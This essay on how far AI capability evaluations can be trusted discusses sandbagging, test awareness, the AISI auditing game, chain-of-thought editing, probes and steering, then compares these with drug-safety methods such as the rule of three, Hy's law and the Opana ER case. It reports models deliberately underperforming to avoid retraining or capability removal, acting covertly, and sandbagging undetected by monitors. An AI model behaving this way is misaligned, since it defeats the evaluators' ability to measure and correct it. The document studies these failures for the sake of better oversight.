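| Poor demonstrations, or too few early successes to reward | Too low | Hide a known ability in a copy of the model and check that the same training recovers it |
| Training that damages the model | Too low | Measure general abilities before and after, and keep the best score from any version |
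| Training data that gives away test answers | Too high | Train and test on facts that nobody can infer from one another |
| Training that teaches a new ability | Too high for people who can only write prompts | Give the same training to a similar model that lacks the ability |
| Guessing from the form of the answers | Too high | Remove questions that models can answer without seeing the question |

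The similar model serves as a control group. Suppose fine-tuning raises a model's score from 30% to 60%, while the same fine-tuning raises the similar model, which was trained on filtered data, from 30% to 40%. About 10 points of the first model's 30-point gain could come from teaching, and the other 20 probably reflect something it already had. For a customer who can only write prompts, 50% would be a better estimate of the ceiling than 60%, but for a thief who can fine-tune the model, the ceiling would still be at least 60%.

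Few evaluators could use this control on a large model, because somebody would have to pay to pre-train the twin. An older or smaller model is a cheaper substitute, but it may learn more slowly, which would lead evaluators to underestimate how much the training taught. Fine-tuning on unrelated text costs much less. O'Brien and colleagues found that training on encyclopedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking but left the filtered models' knowledge of biological threats unchanged. Encyclopedia articles on other subjects can't teach a model much about pathogens, so if its score on pathogens rises, it probably had the knowledge already. If the score doesn't rise, the model may still have the knowledge, because this training may have been too mild to undo the suppression.

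An evaluator can test her fine-tuning method by hiding a known ability in a copy of the model and trying to recover it. If she can't, the method's failure to find a dangerous ability is weak evidence that the model lacks one. Success is harder to interpret because a planted ability may be easier or harder to recover than a natural one. Greenblatt and colleagues suspect that the abilities they planted were unusually easy to recover, but Deeb and Roger warn that unlearning can look more robust when researchers test it on facts they recently added by fine-tuning than on facts from pre-training.

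## Models that underperform on purpose or recognise a test

Researchers hid known abilities in models to check whether fine-tuning could recover them. A dishonest developer could hide abilities in the same way to get a dangerous model through an outside evaluation. Some models have also underperformed on tests after inferring that a high score would count against them.

### How a low score can mislead

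An evaluator who infers low capability from a low score relies on an argument like this:

1. If the model could do the task, it would have succeeded in this test.
2. It failed.
3. Therefore, it can't do the task.

Poor tools or a small token budget can make the first premise false, but better elicitation can fix that. Sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming on a test, can make the premise false even when the tools and budget are good.

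A developer sandbags by setting a model up to do badly, for instance by training it to imitate a weaker model whenever it sees typical test questions. The score then doesn't measure what the same weights could do for someone who knows how to unlock them. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, point out that a developer could also do this by accident. Shallow unlearning might hide a dangerous ability instead of removing it, and training against explicit refusals might teach a model to underperform without saying so.

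A model sandbags on its own initiative when it underperforms on purpose because it expects a good score to have consequences such as retraining or a cancelled release. Extra attempts don't help much, because a model that withholds the right answer every time will score zero however many attempts it gets. Raising the number from twenty to two thousand only makes that score look more precise.

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone is testing it. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) examines both whether models can distinguish tests from real use and whether they tend to do so. A model that never mentions a test might still identify one if asked. Recognising a test doesn't lower a score by itself, because the model may still do its best. The worry is that the model will try less hard than in real use when the test measures capability,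 or behave better than usual when it measures a propensity, such as deceiving users.

### Early demonstrations

Van der Weij and colleagues published one of the first demonstrations of sandbagging in 2024. According to *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), they instructed a model to answer wrongly if the correct answer might provide dangerous information, and the model then got questions wrong that it readily answered under control instructions. A developer could therefore make a model underperform selectively with one sentence in the system prompt, and an evaluator who could read that prompt would catch it. The experiment doesn't show that a model would sandbag without being told to.

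A later experiment gave the model a reason to underperform instead of instructing it to. The model's stated goal was to advance human progress through mathematical research, and it learned that it would not be deployed if it answered more than half of the questions correctly. It scored lower than it did without this information, and wrote in its chain of thought that it needed to underperform.

*Apollo's GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI's system card)* found that, in a test before release, GPT-5 would underperform on purpose to avoid having capabilities removed, so that it could better achieve a long-term goal. The goals in the system prompt significantly influenced how deceptively it behaved. Because the test situations were constructed, these results are good evidence that models can work out when underperforming would serve a goal, but poor evidence of how often they do so in ordinary evaluations.

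### AISI's auditing game

Taylor and colleagues, most of them at the UK institute (AISI), tested whether evaluators could catch a sandbagging model built to fool them. A red team prepared five models, two of which were password-locked to underperform. The other three were harmless, but two behaved oddly by design to attract suspicion. A blue team of three or four people had to work out which models were sandbagging and on which tasks.

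The blue team had the weights of all five models and, for comparison, a small model it knew to be harmless, Llama 3.1 8B. It spent up to 160 person-hours without training the models, then up to 80 more with training allowed.

| Model | What it did | Blue team's credence in sandbagging, without training | With training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagged on many tasks by imitating Llama 3.1 8B | 25% | 96% |
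| Oak | Sandbagged only on hacking challenges | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Harmless; overused double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Harmless; switched languages while reasoning | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Harmless; a copy of Llama 3.1 8B padded with layers that did nothing | 95% | 95% |

The blue team classified one model correctly in the first phase and two in the second. Its estimates of the chance that each model was sandbagging are probably exaggerated, because to win it had to give at least 90% to every sandbagger and no more than 50% to every harmless model.

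Reading transcripts failed to expose Cedar because the red team had trained it to match Llama 3.1 8B's next-token probabilities, which made its mistakes look like those of a weak model. An automated transcript reader flagged Baobab, partly because its accuracy of 49.9% was suspiciously close to 50%. The auditing team also distrusted Yew for repeating commands that had already failed, although Yew was the same model as the trusted reference model.

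Prompting also misled the team, which tried sixteen system prompts, including Bible verses, in the hope that a sandbagging model would improve more than a harmless one. Harmless models often improved just as much. At the end of the first phase, the team wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar".

The most useful evidence in that phase came from probes, which look for signs of deception in a model's internal states. They gave high readings for Cedar on many tasks. But Baobab's double negatives also caused high readings, and one probe on Oak produced a pattern nobody could interpret. The team didn't trust the probes enough to act on their readings.

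Once the team could fine-tune the models, it began training them on a single correct transcript from the task being tested. Cedar's scores rose above the level that its password unlocked, which convinced the team that Cedar was sandbagging. The team ran out of time to try this on Yew or on the hacking challenges. Taylor and colleagues did so afterwards and found that it would have raised Oak's hacking score by about 35 percentage points.

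A large gain doesn't prove that a model was sandbagging. Oak's password raised its hacking score by only 13 points, so most of its 35-point gain must have come from something else. Baobab gained 10 points on hard science questions although it wasn't sandbagging. This matters less in a worst-case test, because the evaluator mainly needs the higher score and can often leave open why the first one was low. Taylor and colleagues recommend training to remove possible sandbagging, even when nobody can tell whether it was present.

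That training has to be on the task being tested. Training Oak on other tasks didn't improve its hacking score, so an evaluator testing for hacking needs correct demonstrations of hacking. Training the models not to refuse brought refusals close to zero, but the sandbagging models scored no better. A helpful-only model may therefore still sandbag, and an evaluator who has one but can't fine-tune it may never find out.

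After the game, Taylor and colleagues added random noise to the models' weights, thinking it might disrupt the sandbagging before it damaged the ability. On average, the best score with noise was 1.09 times the original on tasks where a model was sandbagging and 1.04 times on tasks where it wasn't, a difference too small and inconsistent to rely on.

Fine-tuning may not work as well on a model that sandbags for its own reasons. Cedar and Oak both came from one base model, and their passwords may have made their abilities easier to recover. They could also sandbag without reasoning about it, whereas a model that reasoned its way into sandbagging might leave evidence in its chain of thought. Such a model might also resist training. For example, if it consistently avoided good answers, an evaluator using reinforcement learning would have nothing to reward.

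### Reading and editing the chain of thought

In the mathematics experiment, anyone who read the chain of thought could see that the model was sandbagging. An evaluator can also edit that text to find out whether awareness of a test affects what a model does:

1. She runs the model and looks in its raw chain of thought for statements that it is probably in a test.
2. She deletes those statements, or inserts one where there was none.
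3. She returns the edited text to the model as if it were the model's own reasoning, and lets it continue.
4. She compares how often the model misbehaves with and without the edit.

An evaluator who can only send queries can't do this, because she needs to read the model's unedited reasoning and write into it. She does not need the model's weights or activations.

In a joint project with OpenAI, Apollo Research used the method on OpenAI's o3 and measured covert actions, such as secretly withholding or distorting task-relevant information. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) reports that the rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2% when the researchers removed reasoning about being tested, and fell from 24.5% to 18.6% when they inserted such reasoning.

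The starting rates differ, presumably because the researchers deleted statements from runs that contained them and inserted statements into runs that didn't. If so, deletion brought the aware runs almost exactly to the level of the unaware ones, while insertion closed only about half the gap. This is fairly strong evidence that the reasoning affected o3's behaviour. But these figures measure how often o3 acted covertly, so they don't show how much capability it would hide in a test.

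The method depends on models writing down what affects their behaviour. According to the news site Forkast, Apollo found that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being in an alignment test in 16% of samples, compared with 43% for a checkpoint of GPT-5.5. The text alone can't show whether the newer model recognised fewer tests or recognised as many and mentioned fewer of them.

OpenAI's *Safety overview*, published on 3 September 2026, states that GPT-6 Astra is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that its chain of thought contains less incriminating information when it misbehaves. The decrease appeared in OpenAI's standard evaluations, according to the system card passages quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*. In adversarial tests, where OpenAI pushed the model to evade monitoring, GPT-6 Astra could sandbag without the monitors detecting it.

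OpenAI found no sign that GPT-6 Astra hid secret reasoning inside ordinary text, and overall the model was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break safety and security restrictions. GPT-6 Astra can sandbag undetected when told to evade monitors, but OpenAI did not report that it sandbags unprompted. OpenAI still concluded that the results show the need for auditing methods that go beyond the chain of thought.

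Some of OpenAI's own measurements have the same weakness. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports on "metagaming", in which a model reasons about how someone will grade, reward or monitor it instead of only about the task. OpenAI revised that part of the card on 9 September to emphasise that the reported rate covers only metagaming that appears in the chain of thought. If a model writes down less of this reasoning, the rate will fall even if the reasoning hasn't changed.

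The reasoning of later models may be even harder to read. GPT-6 Astra uses looped Transformers, which pass information through the same layers several times before producing a token. This allows more computation without written reasoning. The experts Fortune (2026) interviewed were less worried about GPT-6 Astra itself than about other companies extending the technique until nobody could follow a model's reasoning steps.

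### Probes and activation verbalizers

A probe looks for evidence of a concept, such as "this is a test", in a model's activations. One way to build a probe is to collect pairs of prompts that describe the same situation, one presenting it as a test and one not. The evaluator runs the model on both sets, records the activations in a chosen layer, and subtracts one average from the other:

v = (average activation on test prompts) − (average activation on matching prompts)

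The result, v, is a direction in the space of activations. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) describes how to apply such a direction to a new prompt. The evaluator runs the model, takes the activation hₜ at each of the prompt's n tokens, computes how far it points along v, and averages the results:

score = (h₁·v + h₂·v + … + hₙ·v) / n

The evaluator then has to check the probe on prompts of a different kind from those she used to build it. The usual measure is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen test prompt gets a higher score than a randomly chosen ordinary one. It is 0.5 for a useless probe and 1 for a perfect one. She can repeat the check for every layer to find where the signal is strongest.

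None of this is possible with queries alone, because an ordinary interface returns text and not activations. But the evaluator doesn't need a copy of the weights. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) classes several methods that work on one layer at a time as grey-box. A developer could run them on its own servers and show the evaluator only the layers she needs.

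Anthropic used a related tool, which it calls an activation verbalizer, on Claude Mythos Preview. The tool is an earlier version of the model, trained to turn a single activation into a written description. Anthropic applied it to the token just before each of the model's replies in automated audits, in which another model plays out scenarios designed to provoke bad behaviour. A grader then checked the descriptions for signs that Claude Mythos Preview took the scenario for a test.

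Apollo Research cites two figures from this analysis, 6.5% for unspoken awareness and 0.8% for spoken awareness. Both are shares of the model's turns in the audits, after Anthropic removed transcripts that openly mentioned evaluation or monitoring. Anthropic's system card reports no signs of awareness in 83.0% of turns, ambiguous signs in 9.4% and awareness in 7.6%. Subtracting Apollo's two figures from the 7.6% leaves 0.3% of turns in which the awareness was both spoken and detected in the activations. The model therefore mentioned being in a test in about 1.1% of turns, including the 0.8% in which the verbalizer did not detect awareness.

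Apollo attributes the figures to probes and the verbalizer together, but Anthropic's count comes from the verbalizer. Anthropic also built a probe from contrasting prompts, and found it "somewhat noisy" and only weakly correlated with the verbalizer's results. The verbalizer's output can include details that are not in the activations, and Anthropic considers it solid evidence only when a concept appears in it consistently.

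A comparison with real use makes the 6.5% figure more credible. In about 2,700 turns from Anthropic employees' coding sessions, the verbalizer found signs of test awareness in only seven (about 0.3%), so it evidently doesn't report awareness indiscriminately. But coding sessions are less dramatic than audit scenarios, and Anthropic acknowledges that false alarms could be more common in high-stakes real conversations.

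### Steering

A probe can suggest that a model recognises a test, but it can't show whether this recognition changes the model's behaviour. To find that out, an evaluator can steer the model by subtracting the direction v from its activations while it works:

h′ = h − αv

Here α sets how strongly the direction is suppressed. If the model behaves worse with the direction suppressed, its good behaviour may have depended partly on recognising the test. The evaluator has to change activations while the model runs, so she needs either the weights or an interface that makes the change for her.

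Anthropic steered an early version of Mythos Preview with three directions, for awareness of tests, sensitivity to monitoring, and behaving differently when observed. It also steered with directions unrelated to safety, such as the difference between a train arriving and leaving, to check whether steering of any kind changed behaviour. It set the steering strength at roughly the highest level that didn't produce garbled or strange outputs.

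The model mentioned tests less often and misbehaved moderately more. The largest increase was in cooperation with human misuse. Deception rose slightly, but no transcript scored above 4 out of 10 for it. Even with steering, the early Mythos Preview misbehaved less than Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did without it.

### The case for white-box access and parity

In May 2026 Apollo Research and AVERI, a nonprofit that works on AI auditing, used these results to argue for deeper access. They said that more models now recognise tests and that some behave better when they do. The chain of thought reveals only part of this awareness. An outside evaluator who can only query a model therefore can't tell whether its good behaviour would continue after release. Test awareness has already limited at least one evaluation. gentic.news' *The Hidden Challenge of AI Evaluation* quotes a statement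 that Claude Opus 4.6 voiced awareness of being tested so often that Apollo didn't expect to learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments.

Apollo Research and AVERI recommend that evaluators receive at least the raw chain of thought, fine-tuning access, versions with fewer mitigations, all relevant tools and the activations. If a developer steers its model to suppress awareness of tests, outside evaluators should have an interface that does the same. More generally, they propose parity, meaning that outsiders get access functionally equivalent to what the developer's own evaluators used. A developer could refuse only if it showed that the access was unnecessary or that an alternative worked equally well.

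Parity is easier to defend than the proposed minimum. Anthropic has already built its steering tools, so most of the extra work would be letting outsiders use them securely. Its finding that steering had only modest effects is reassuring, but outsiders can't check it without steering the model themselves. Parity gives outsiders nothing if a developer never runs such tests, and it could give a developer a reason not to start. The proposed minimum would cover that case, but it goes beyond AL1 and includes activations, which belong to AL3. Charnock and colleagues knew of no precedent for AL3 in January 2026.

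Apollo and AVERI go further than their evidence when they write that evaluators must assume a model is always aware of being tested and that this awareness materially affects any black-box result. The verbalizer detected no sign of awareness in most of Mythos Preview's turns. Unspoken awareness was especially common in some scenarios, but Anthropic saw no obvious difference in the model's alignment scores on them. The assumption makes more sense as a precaution in tests where a mistake would have very serious consequences.

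They also argue that training suppresses signals in activations less easily than in text. That may hold as long as developers don't train on those signals. Anthropic says it never used the internal features it monitored as a direct training signal. But Taylor and colleagues cite earlier work in which training did hide behaviour from white-box detectors, and they barred their red team from using such training. Probes should therefore work better on a model that sandbags by accident than on one whose developer set out to deceive the evaluator.

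Steering can distort the behaviour it is supposed to reveal. In one Mythos Preview transcript, the model searched for login credentials it had no permission to use. When Anthropic amplified a feature related to unsafe and risky code, the model often stopped and refused. When Anthropic suppressed the same feature, the model also stopped searching for credentials, but it pursued the task by ordinary means. An evaluator who tried only amplifying or only suppressing the feature could have misread what it does.

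A model may also detect the steering itself. In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera (2025) fine-tuned seven models to recognise when someone had injected a concept into their activations. The best detected 95.5% of injections of concepts it had not seen in training, with no false alarms on clean inputs. Although the models could detect injections, they were easier to steer than before the fine-tuning. They learned to detect steering from special training, so the result gives evaluators a reason to check for this ability but doesn't show that current models usually have it.

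The o3 and Mythos Preview experiments also concern propensity, and Apollo and AVERI's argument is about loss of control, not misuse. In a misuse test, the evaluator mainly wants to know what the model can do. The most relevant steering result is that steering increased cooperation with misuse, but an evaluator could probably get that cooperation more simply from a helpful-only model. To uncover hidden capability, she should usually start by fine-tuning the model on correct examples. In AISI's game, this recovered the locked abilities more reliably than probes detected them.

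White-box access is more useful in a capability test when nobody can write a correct demonstration or reliably judge the answer, as may happen with open-ended research. An unusual probe reading would then give the evaluator a reason to distrust a low score, but it would not reveal the true score.

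## How drug regulators bound adverse effects before approval

Drug regulators also have to decide how much to trust a test that found nothing dangerous. A company typically gives a new drug to a few thousand people before seeking approval, and a drug that causes liver failure in one patient in 10,000 will probably cause no cases among them. Regulators therefore work out how large a risk the trials could have missed and look for signs of rare harm that are easier to find than the harm itself. They have had decades to learn where these methods fail, though the methods may not carry over to AI.

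### From animal studies to the market

A company first gives the drug to animals at rising doses and finds the highest dose that causes no observed harm. Toxicologists convert this to an equivalent human dose, usually by scaling for body surface area, then divide it by a safety factor, normally at least 10. The factor allows for the possibility that people may be more sensitive than the animals, and some people more sensitive than others. The result is an upper limit on the dose for the first volunteers.

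Phase 1 trials usually involve a small number of healthy volunteers. Investigators start with a low dose, watch for side effects and raise the dose in steps. In phase 2, they look for a dose that works, often in a few hundred patients. In phase 3, they compare the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment in hundreds or thousands of patients. The company then applies for approval from a regulator, such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). After approval, doctors, patients and the company report suspected side effects, including rare ones that can appear once enough people take the drug.

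Animal studies are good at catching drugs that poison anyone who takes enough. FDA's *Drug-Induced Liver Injury* (2009), a guidance document for companies, notes that developers generally reject such drugs before human trials. But drugs that have caused severe liver injury in a few susceptible people have generally shown no clear liver toxicity in animals. A larger safety factor would not have helped much with most of these drugs, because the injury did not clearly depend on dose.

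### TGN1412

The German company TeGenero developed the antibody TGN1412 to treat leukaemia and autoimmune diseases. It activated T cells, a type of immune cell, through a receptor called CD28. Monkeys tolerated 50 mg per kilogram of body weight without observed harm. Scaling by body surface area gives a human equivalent of about 16 mg/kg, and a safety factor of 10 reduces that to 1.6 mg/kg. TeGenero chose a starting dose of 0.1 mg/kg, one five-hundredth of the monkeys' dose.

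On 13 March 2006, investigators at a trial unit in Northwick Park Hospital, London, gave this dose to six healthy men and a placebo to two others. They treated the men about ten minutes apart, which left little time to see how one reacted before treating the next. Within 90 minutes, the six men given the drug were ill. Their immune systems released huge quantities of signalling proteins, a reaction called a cytokine storm, and they developed multiple organ failure. All six survived after intensive care, but one lost his toes and parts of several fingers.

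The UK medicines regulator found no contamination or dosing error, so the drug itself had caused the reaction. Laboratory work later traced the difference between species to the group of T cells that produced the reaction, which carry CD28 in humans but not in the monkeys. A safety factor can correct for people being more sensitive than animals, but without CD28 on those cells, the monkeys might not have reacted even to a much higher dose.

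Ordinary tests on human blood cells also did not show the reaction. British government scientists reproduced it only after they fixed the antibody to a surface instead of leaving it in solution. By later estimates, the starting dose was enough to occupy around 90% of the target receptors, so it was not a low dose for human cells.

An expert group appointed by the UK government recommended that investigators choosing the first dose of a high-risk drug also estimate the lowest dose likely to have any biological effect in people. It advised them to start with either that dose or the one given by the existing method, whichever was lower, and to treat one volunteer first and wait before treating the next. The European Medicines Agency adopted similar advice in 2007 and expanded it in 2017.

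### The rule of three

Suppose that nobody in a trial of n patients suffers a particular side effect. If each patient has the same chance p of suffering it, independently of the others, the chance of seeing no cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on p is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. If the true rate were above 3/n, the chance of seeing no cases in the trial would have been less than 5%.

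If none of 3,000 patients has a particular side effect, the upper limit on its rate is about 1 in 1,000. The drug could be harmless, or it could injure 1,000 people among a million users. FDA uses the same rule in reverse to work out how many people a company must study. A company needs about 3,000 subjects to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a side effect that affects 1 person in 1,000.

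Regulators and drug companies from Europe, Japan and the United States set common standards through a body called ICH. Its guideline E1 covers drugs taken for more than six months to treat conditions that are not life-threatening. The patient numbers below come from the European Medicines Agency's *ICH Topic E 1 Population Exposure* (1995), and the limits follow from the rule of three.

| Patients exposed | 95% upper limit if none has the side effect |
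|---|---|
| 100 for one year | 3% |
| 300 for six months | 1% |
| 600 for six months | 0.5% |
| 1,500 in all, including short exposures | 0.2%, or 1 in 500 |

The guideline itself gives the 3% figure for the 100 patients. It sets separate numbers for different durations because the 1,500 include people who took the drug only briefly, who provide no evidence about harm that starts in the eighth month. Regulators in the US and Japan require the one-year data before approval, while those in Europe may accept it afterwards. Companies should study more people if animal results or similar drugs suggest late-developing harm, or if the drug's benefit is small.

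ICH does not expect trials to characterise side effects rarer than 1 in 1,000. Among 1,500 patients, a side effect with that rate has about a 78% chance of appearing at least once, and one with a rate of 1 in 10,000 has about a 14% chance. Some companies study fewer people than the ICH guideline recommends. Of 84 new medicines for chronic use, 67 met its criteria for one-year exposure. The guideline was still in effect in June 2026, according to the European Medicines Agency's *ICH E1 Population exposure*.

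The calculation is also valid only if investigators would notice a case and future patients resemble those in the trial. A trial of healthy 40-year-olds, however large, may provide little evidence about the risks of a drug that mainly harms frail 80-year-olds.

### Heart attacks and diabetes drugs

The rule of three is little use for heart attacks, because some patients will have one whether or not they take the drug. Regulators need to compare the rate among patients taking the drug with the rate in a control group. FDA's *Diabetes Mellitus* (2008) set limits on the risk ratio, the rate of serious cardiovascular events on the new drug divided by the rate in the control group.

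| Upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the risk ratio | What FDA recommended |
|---|---|
| 1.8 or higher | Run a large safety trial before applying for approval |
| Between 1.3 and 1.8 | If the benefits justify approval, run a required trial afterwards to show that the upper end is below 1.3 |
| Below 1.3 | Generally no further cardiovascular trial |

The FDA wanted the trials to include older and sicker patients, who have more heart attacks and would probably take the drug after approval. An independent committee would decide which events counted, without knowing which treatment each patient had received. The FDA also warned companies not to rely on the upper end of the interval alone. An estimated ratio of 1.5 would not be reassuring even if the upper end was below 1.8.

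The two limits require very different amounts of evidence. With treatment and control groups of equal size, the upper end of the interval is roughly

estimated ratio × exp(1.96 × 2 / √d)

where d is the total number of events in both groups. If the estimated ratio is exactly 1, the upper end falls below 1.8 after 45 events, but it takes 224 to get below 1.3. If 2% of patients have an event each year, companies would need about 2,250 patient-years of data for the first limit and 11,200 for the second. This is probably why FDA let them do part of the work after approval.

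FDA withdrew the 2008 guidance in March 2020. FDA's *Type 2 Diabetes Mellitus* (2020) explains that none of the completed trials had found an increased risk of ischaemic events, which result from reduced blood flow, and some had found a lower risk. Outside advisers told FDA to base requirements for later trials on warning signs in each drug's own data rather than apply one rule to every drug.

FDA now recommends that companies provide at least 4,000 patient-years of exposure in phase 3 trials, including 1,500 patients treated for at least a year and 500 for at least two years. They should include at least 500 patients with moderate to severe kidney disease, 600 with cardiovascular disease and 600 over 65, although one patient can count in several groups. RAPS's *FDA revamps safety testing for new type 2 diabetes* notes that FDA no longer recommends that every company "uniformly rule out a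 specific degree of risk". The limits of 1.8 and 1.3 are therefore no longer FDA's policy, although FDA still marked their replacement as a draft in May 2026.

The trials' results do not show that the old limits were pointless. Companies may have dropped riskier drugs before starting such expensive trials, in which case those drugs would not appear in the record.

### Hy's law

Severe liver injury, which kills the patient or requires a transplant, is usually too rare for trials to detect. Most drugs withdrawn for causing it did so in at most 1 in 10,000 users. To rule out a rate of 1 in 10,000 directly, a company would need to treat about 30,000 patients without a case.

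The FDA looks for a milder injury that predicts the severe one. Damaged liver cells leak enzymes called aminotransferases into the blood. A rise in these enzymes is a poor warning by itself, because drugs such as tacrine can raise them in up to half of patients without causing severe injury. The liver also has far more capacity than it needs to remove bilirubin, a yellow waste product, so if bilirubin rises as well, the damage must be extensive. Hyman Zimmerman, a liver specialist, observed that 10% to 50% of patients with jaundice from this kind of drug injury died.

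A Hy's law case, named after him, has three features:

- Aminotransferases rise to at least three times the upper limit of normal.
- Bilirubin rises above twice its upper limit, without initial signs of blocked bile flow.
- Doctors can find no other explanation, such as viral hepatitis or another drug.

FDA also checks whether such enzyme rises are more common with the drug than in the control group. It estimates that severe injury will occur about a tenth as often as Hy's law cases. Large studies in Spain and Sweden supported this estimate. About 10% of patients with drug-induced liver injury and raised bilirubin or jaundice died or needed a transplant. If a drug causes severe injury in 1 in 10,000 people, it should cause a Hy's law case in about 1 in 1,000. A company that studies 3,000 people then has a 95% chance of finding at least one such case.

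Trials of dilevalol, a drug for high blood pressure, produced two Hy's law cases in about 1,000 people. FDA did not approve it, and a study of patients in Portugal, where the drug was on sale, found fatal liver injury. In 2009, FDA knew of no drug that had produced Hy's law cases and later proved not to cause severe liver injury.

A trial without any Hy's law cases is less informative. If 3,000 patients have none, the upper limit on their rate is about 1 in 1,000. If one in ten cases becomes severe, the limit for severe injury is 1 in 10,000, but if half do, the top of Zimmerman's range, it is 1 in 2,000. Some drugs also damage the liver by a different mechanism that may not cause early warning signs.

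If investigators stop the drug whenever liver enzymes rise slightly, they protect the patients but may never learn whether the injury would have progressed. FDA recommends repeating the blood tests within 48 to 72 hours once enzymes exceed three times the upper limit of normal, and considering stopping the drug if bilirubin also exceeds twice its limit. FDA still listed this guidance as final in February 2026.

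### The thorough QT study

Some drugs can cause torsade de pointes, a potentially fatal heart rhythm disturbance. The rate was often below 1 in 10,000 even for drugs withdrawn because of it. The risk tends to be higher when a drug lengthens the QT interval, the time the heart's main pumping chambers take to activate and recover electrically. Investigators can measure this interval on an electrocardiogram and correct it for heart rate, which gives the QTc.

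Under ICH guideline E14, adopted in 2005, companies measure a drug's effect on the QT interval in a thorough QT study. *Cardiac Safety Investigations* (2015) describes the usual design, in which investigators randomly assign four treatments: the normal dose, a higher dose, a placebo, and moxifloxacin, an antibiotic that slightly lengthens the interval. The higher dose represents patients whose blood levels of the drug become unusually high, for example because their kidneys clear it slowly. Moxifloxacin is included because if investigators cannot detect its known effect, their failure to find one from the new drug is little evidence that the drug has none.

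The company must show that the upper limit of the one-sided 95% confidence interval for the drug's largest average effect on the QT interval is below 10 milliseconds. *Should you run a dedicated TQT study* quotes this criterion from E14. Suppose the estimated effect is 4 milliseconds. With a standard error of 2, the upper limit is 4 + 1.645 × 2, or 7.3 milliseconds, and the drug passes. With a standard error of 4, the upper limit is 10.6 milliseconds and the drug fails, even though the estimate is the same. The company therefore has a reason to run a large, careful study.

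These studies can be fairly small because they measure an effect in every participant rather than counting rare events. Several from 2008 and 2009 enrolled between 31 and 184 people. But a change in the QTc is only an indirect sign of danger, and the studies do not estimate how many patients would develop a rhythm disturbance. The results mainly help determine how closely investigators should monitor patients' hearts in later trials.

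*ECG evaluation in early clinical trials* quotes a revision that lets companies use data from earlier trials, instead of a separate study, to model how the QTc changes with the amount of drug in the blood. The upper end of the two-sided 90% confidence interval for that change must be below 10 milliseconds at the highest exposure expected in practice. This requires the same confidence as before, because the interval leaves 5% above its upper end. If the trials tested exposures far enough above that level, the company does not need a separate positive control such as moxifloxacin.

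### Trying to defeat a tablet's protection

With opioid painkillers, regulators also have to consider people who deliberately misuse the drug. Some companies design tablets that are hard to crush or dissolve, so that people cannot easily snort or inject them. FDA's *Abuse-Deterrent Opioids* (2015) divides the evidence for such designs into four categories:

1. Laboratory staff try to defeat the tablet's protection.
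2. Investigators measure how much of the drug enters people's blood, and how quickly, from intact and manipulated tablets.
3. People who use opioids recreationally rate how much they like the manipulated product, a comparison drug and a placebo.
4. Researchers study how people actually abuse the product after approval.

In adversarial laboratory tests, staff try simple and sophisticated methods until they defeat the protection, and they record how much effort it took. Companies can also ask people who abuse opioids what they would try. The studies in people then use the manipulation that released the most drug, which is the worst case the laboratory found.

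A tablet that passes these tests can still be abused. FDA calls a product abuse-deterrent if it meaningfully reduces abuse compared with another product. As of 2015, no abuse-deterrent technology had proved successful against the most common method of abuse, swallowing several intact tablets or capsules. FDA warned that blocking one route could push people towards a more dangerous one. For example, a tablet that people cannot snort but can still inject might increase the spread of infectious disease. FDA still listed the guidance as final in March 2026.

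### Reformulated Opana ER

In 2006, FDA approved Opana ER, Endo Pharmaceuticals' slow-release tablet of oxymorphone, a strong opioid. Endo later designed a harder tablet that formed a gel in liquid, intending it to resist snorting and injection. FDA approved the new version in December 2011 but did not let Endo label it abuse-deterrent, because the data did not support the claim (Fields, 2017, *Regulatory History of Opana ER*). The new tablet replaced the old one in early 2012.

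The design did make snorting less attractive. In an Endo study, 38 recreational users rated the manipulated tablet at 70 out of 100 for liking, compared with 88 for the same dose of pure oxymorphone powder. A score of 50 meant neither liking nor disliking. The tablet produced less than half the powder's peak concentration in the blood.

The evidence on injection was much less reassuring. In the one direct laboratory comparison in Endo's 2010 application, testers drew 26% of the drug from the new tablet into a syringe but only 0.4% from the old one. A result from a single set of conditions proves little about what users would do, but it was a reason to test further.

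FDA's own laboratories tested the new tablet in July and August 2016 and prepared injectable solutions that were probably strong enough to produce the effect users wanted. In March 2017, James Tolliver, an FDA pharmacologist, presented slides concluding that the findings "might predict a shift to the intravenous route" among some users. By then, more than five years after approval, there was already evidence of such a shift.

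There had also been two outbreaks of disease. *CDC Outbreak Investigations Involving OPANA ER* (Brooks, 2017) describes 15 cases in Tennessee in 2012 of an illness resembling thrombotic thrombocytopenic purpura, a serious blood-clotting disorder. Among the patients without sepsis, 7 of 8 had injected Opana ER, compared with 8 of 28 people in a control group. The odds ratio of 17.5 indicates a strong association, but its size was very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.8 to 166.

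An HIV outbreak followed in Scott County, Indiana, in 2015. The Pharmaceutical Journal's *FDA requests first opioid removal from market after abuse sparks HIV outbreak* calls it the largest in the state's history. Researchers privately interviewed 25 people who injected drugs, 22 of whom mainly injected Opana ER. Some participants said they had started injecting because they could no longer crush and snort the tablets. The new formulation also led users to inject more often per session, and the high price encouraged them to share tablets and equipment.

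Endo disputed that the new tablet had caused a general shift to injection. It argued that injection had risen at first in Tennessee but then stabilised, and was stable or falling in other states (Scrip, 2017). Jana McAninch, an FDA epidemiologist, found the evidence of a shift compelling. According to Fox News, FDA staff had acknowledged that the trend began before the new tablet reached the market and that abuse rates were similarly high for generic oxymorphone.

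The interviews show that the new design led some people to inject. Because the researchers interviewed only people who injected, they could not tell how many people the design moved to injection, or how many it deterred from abusing the drug at all. FDA therefore had good evidence that the safeguard had caused harm, but not a precise estimate of how much.

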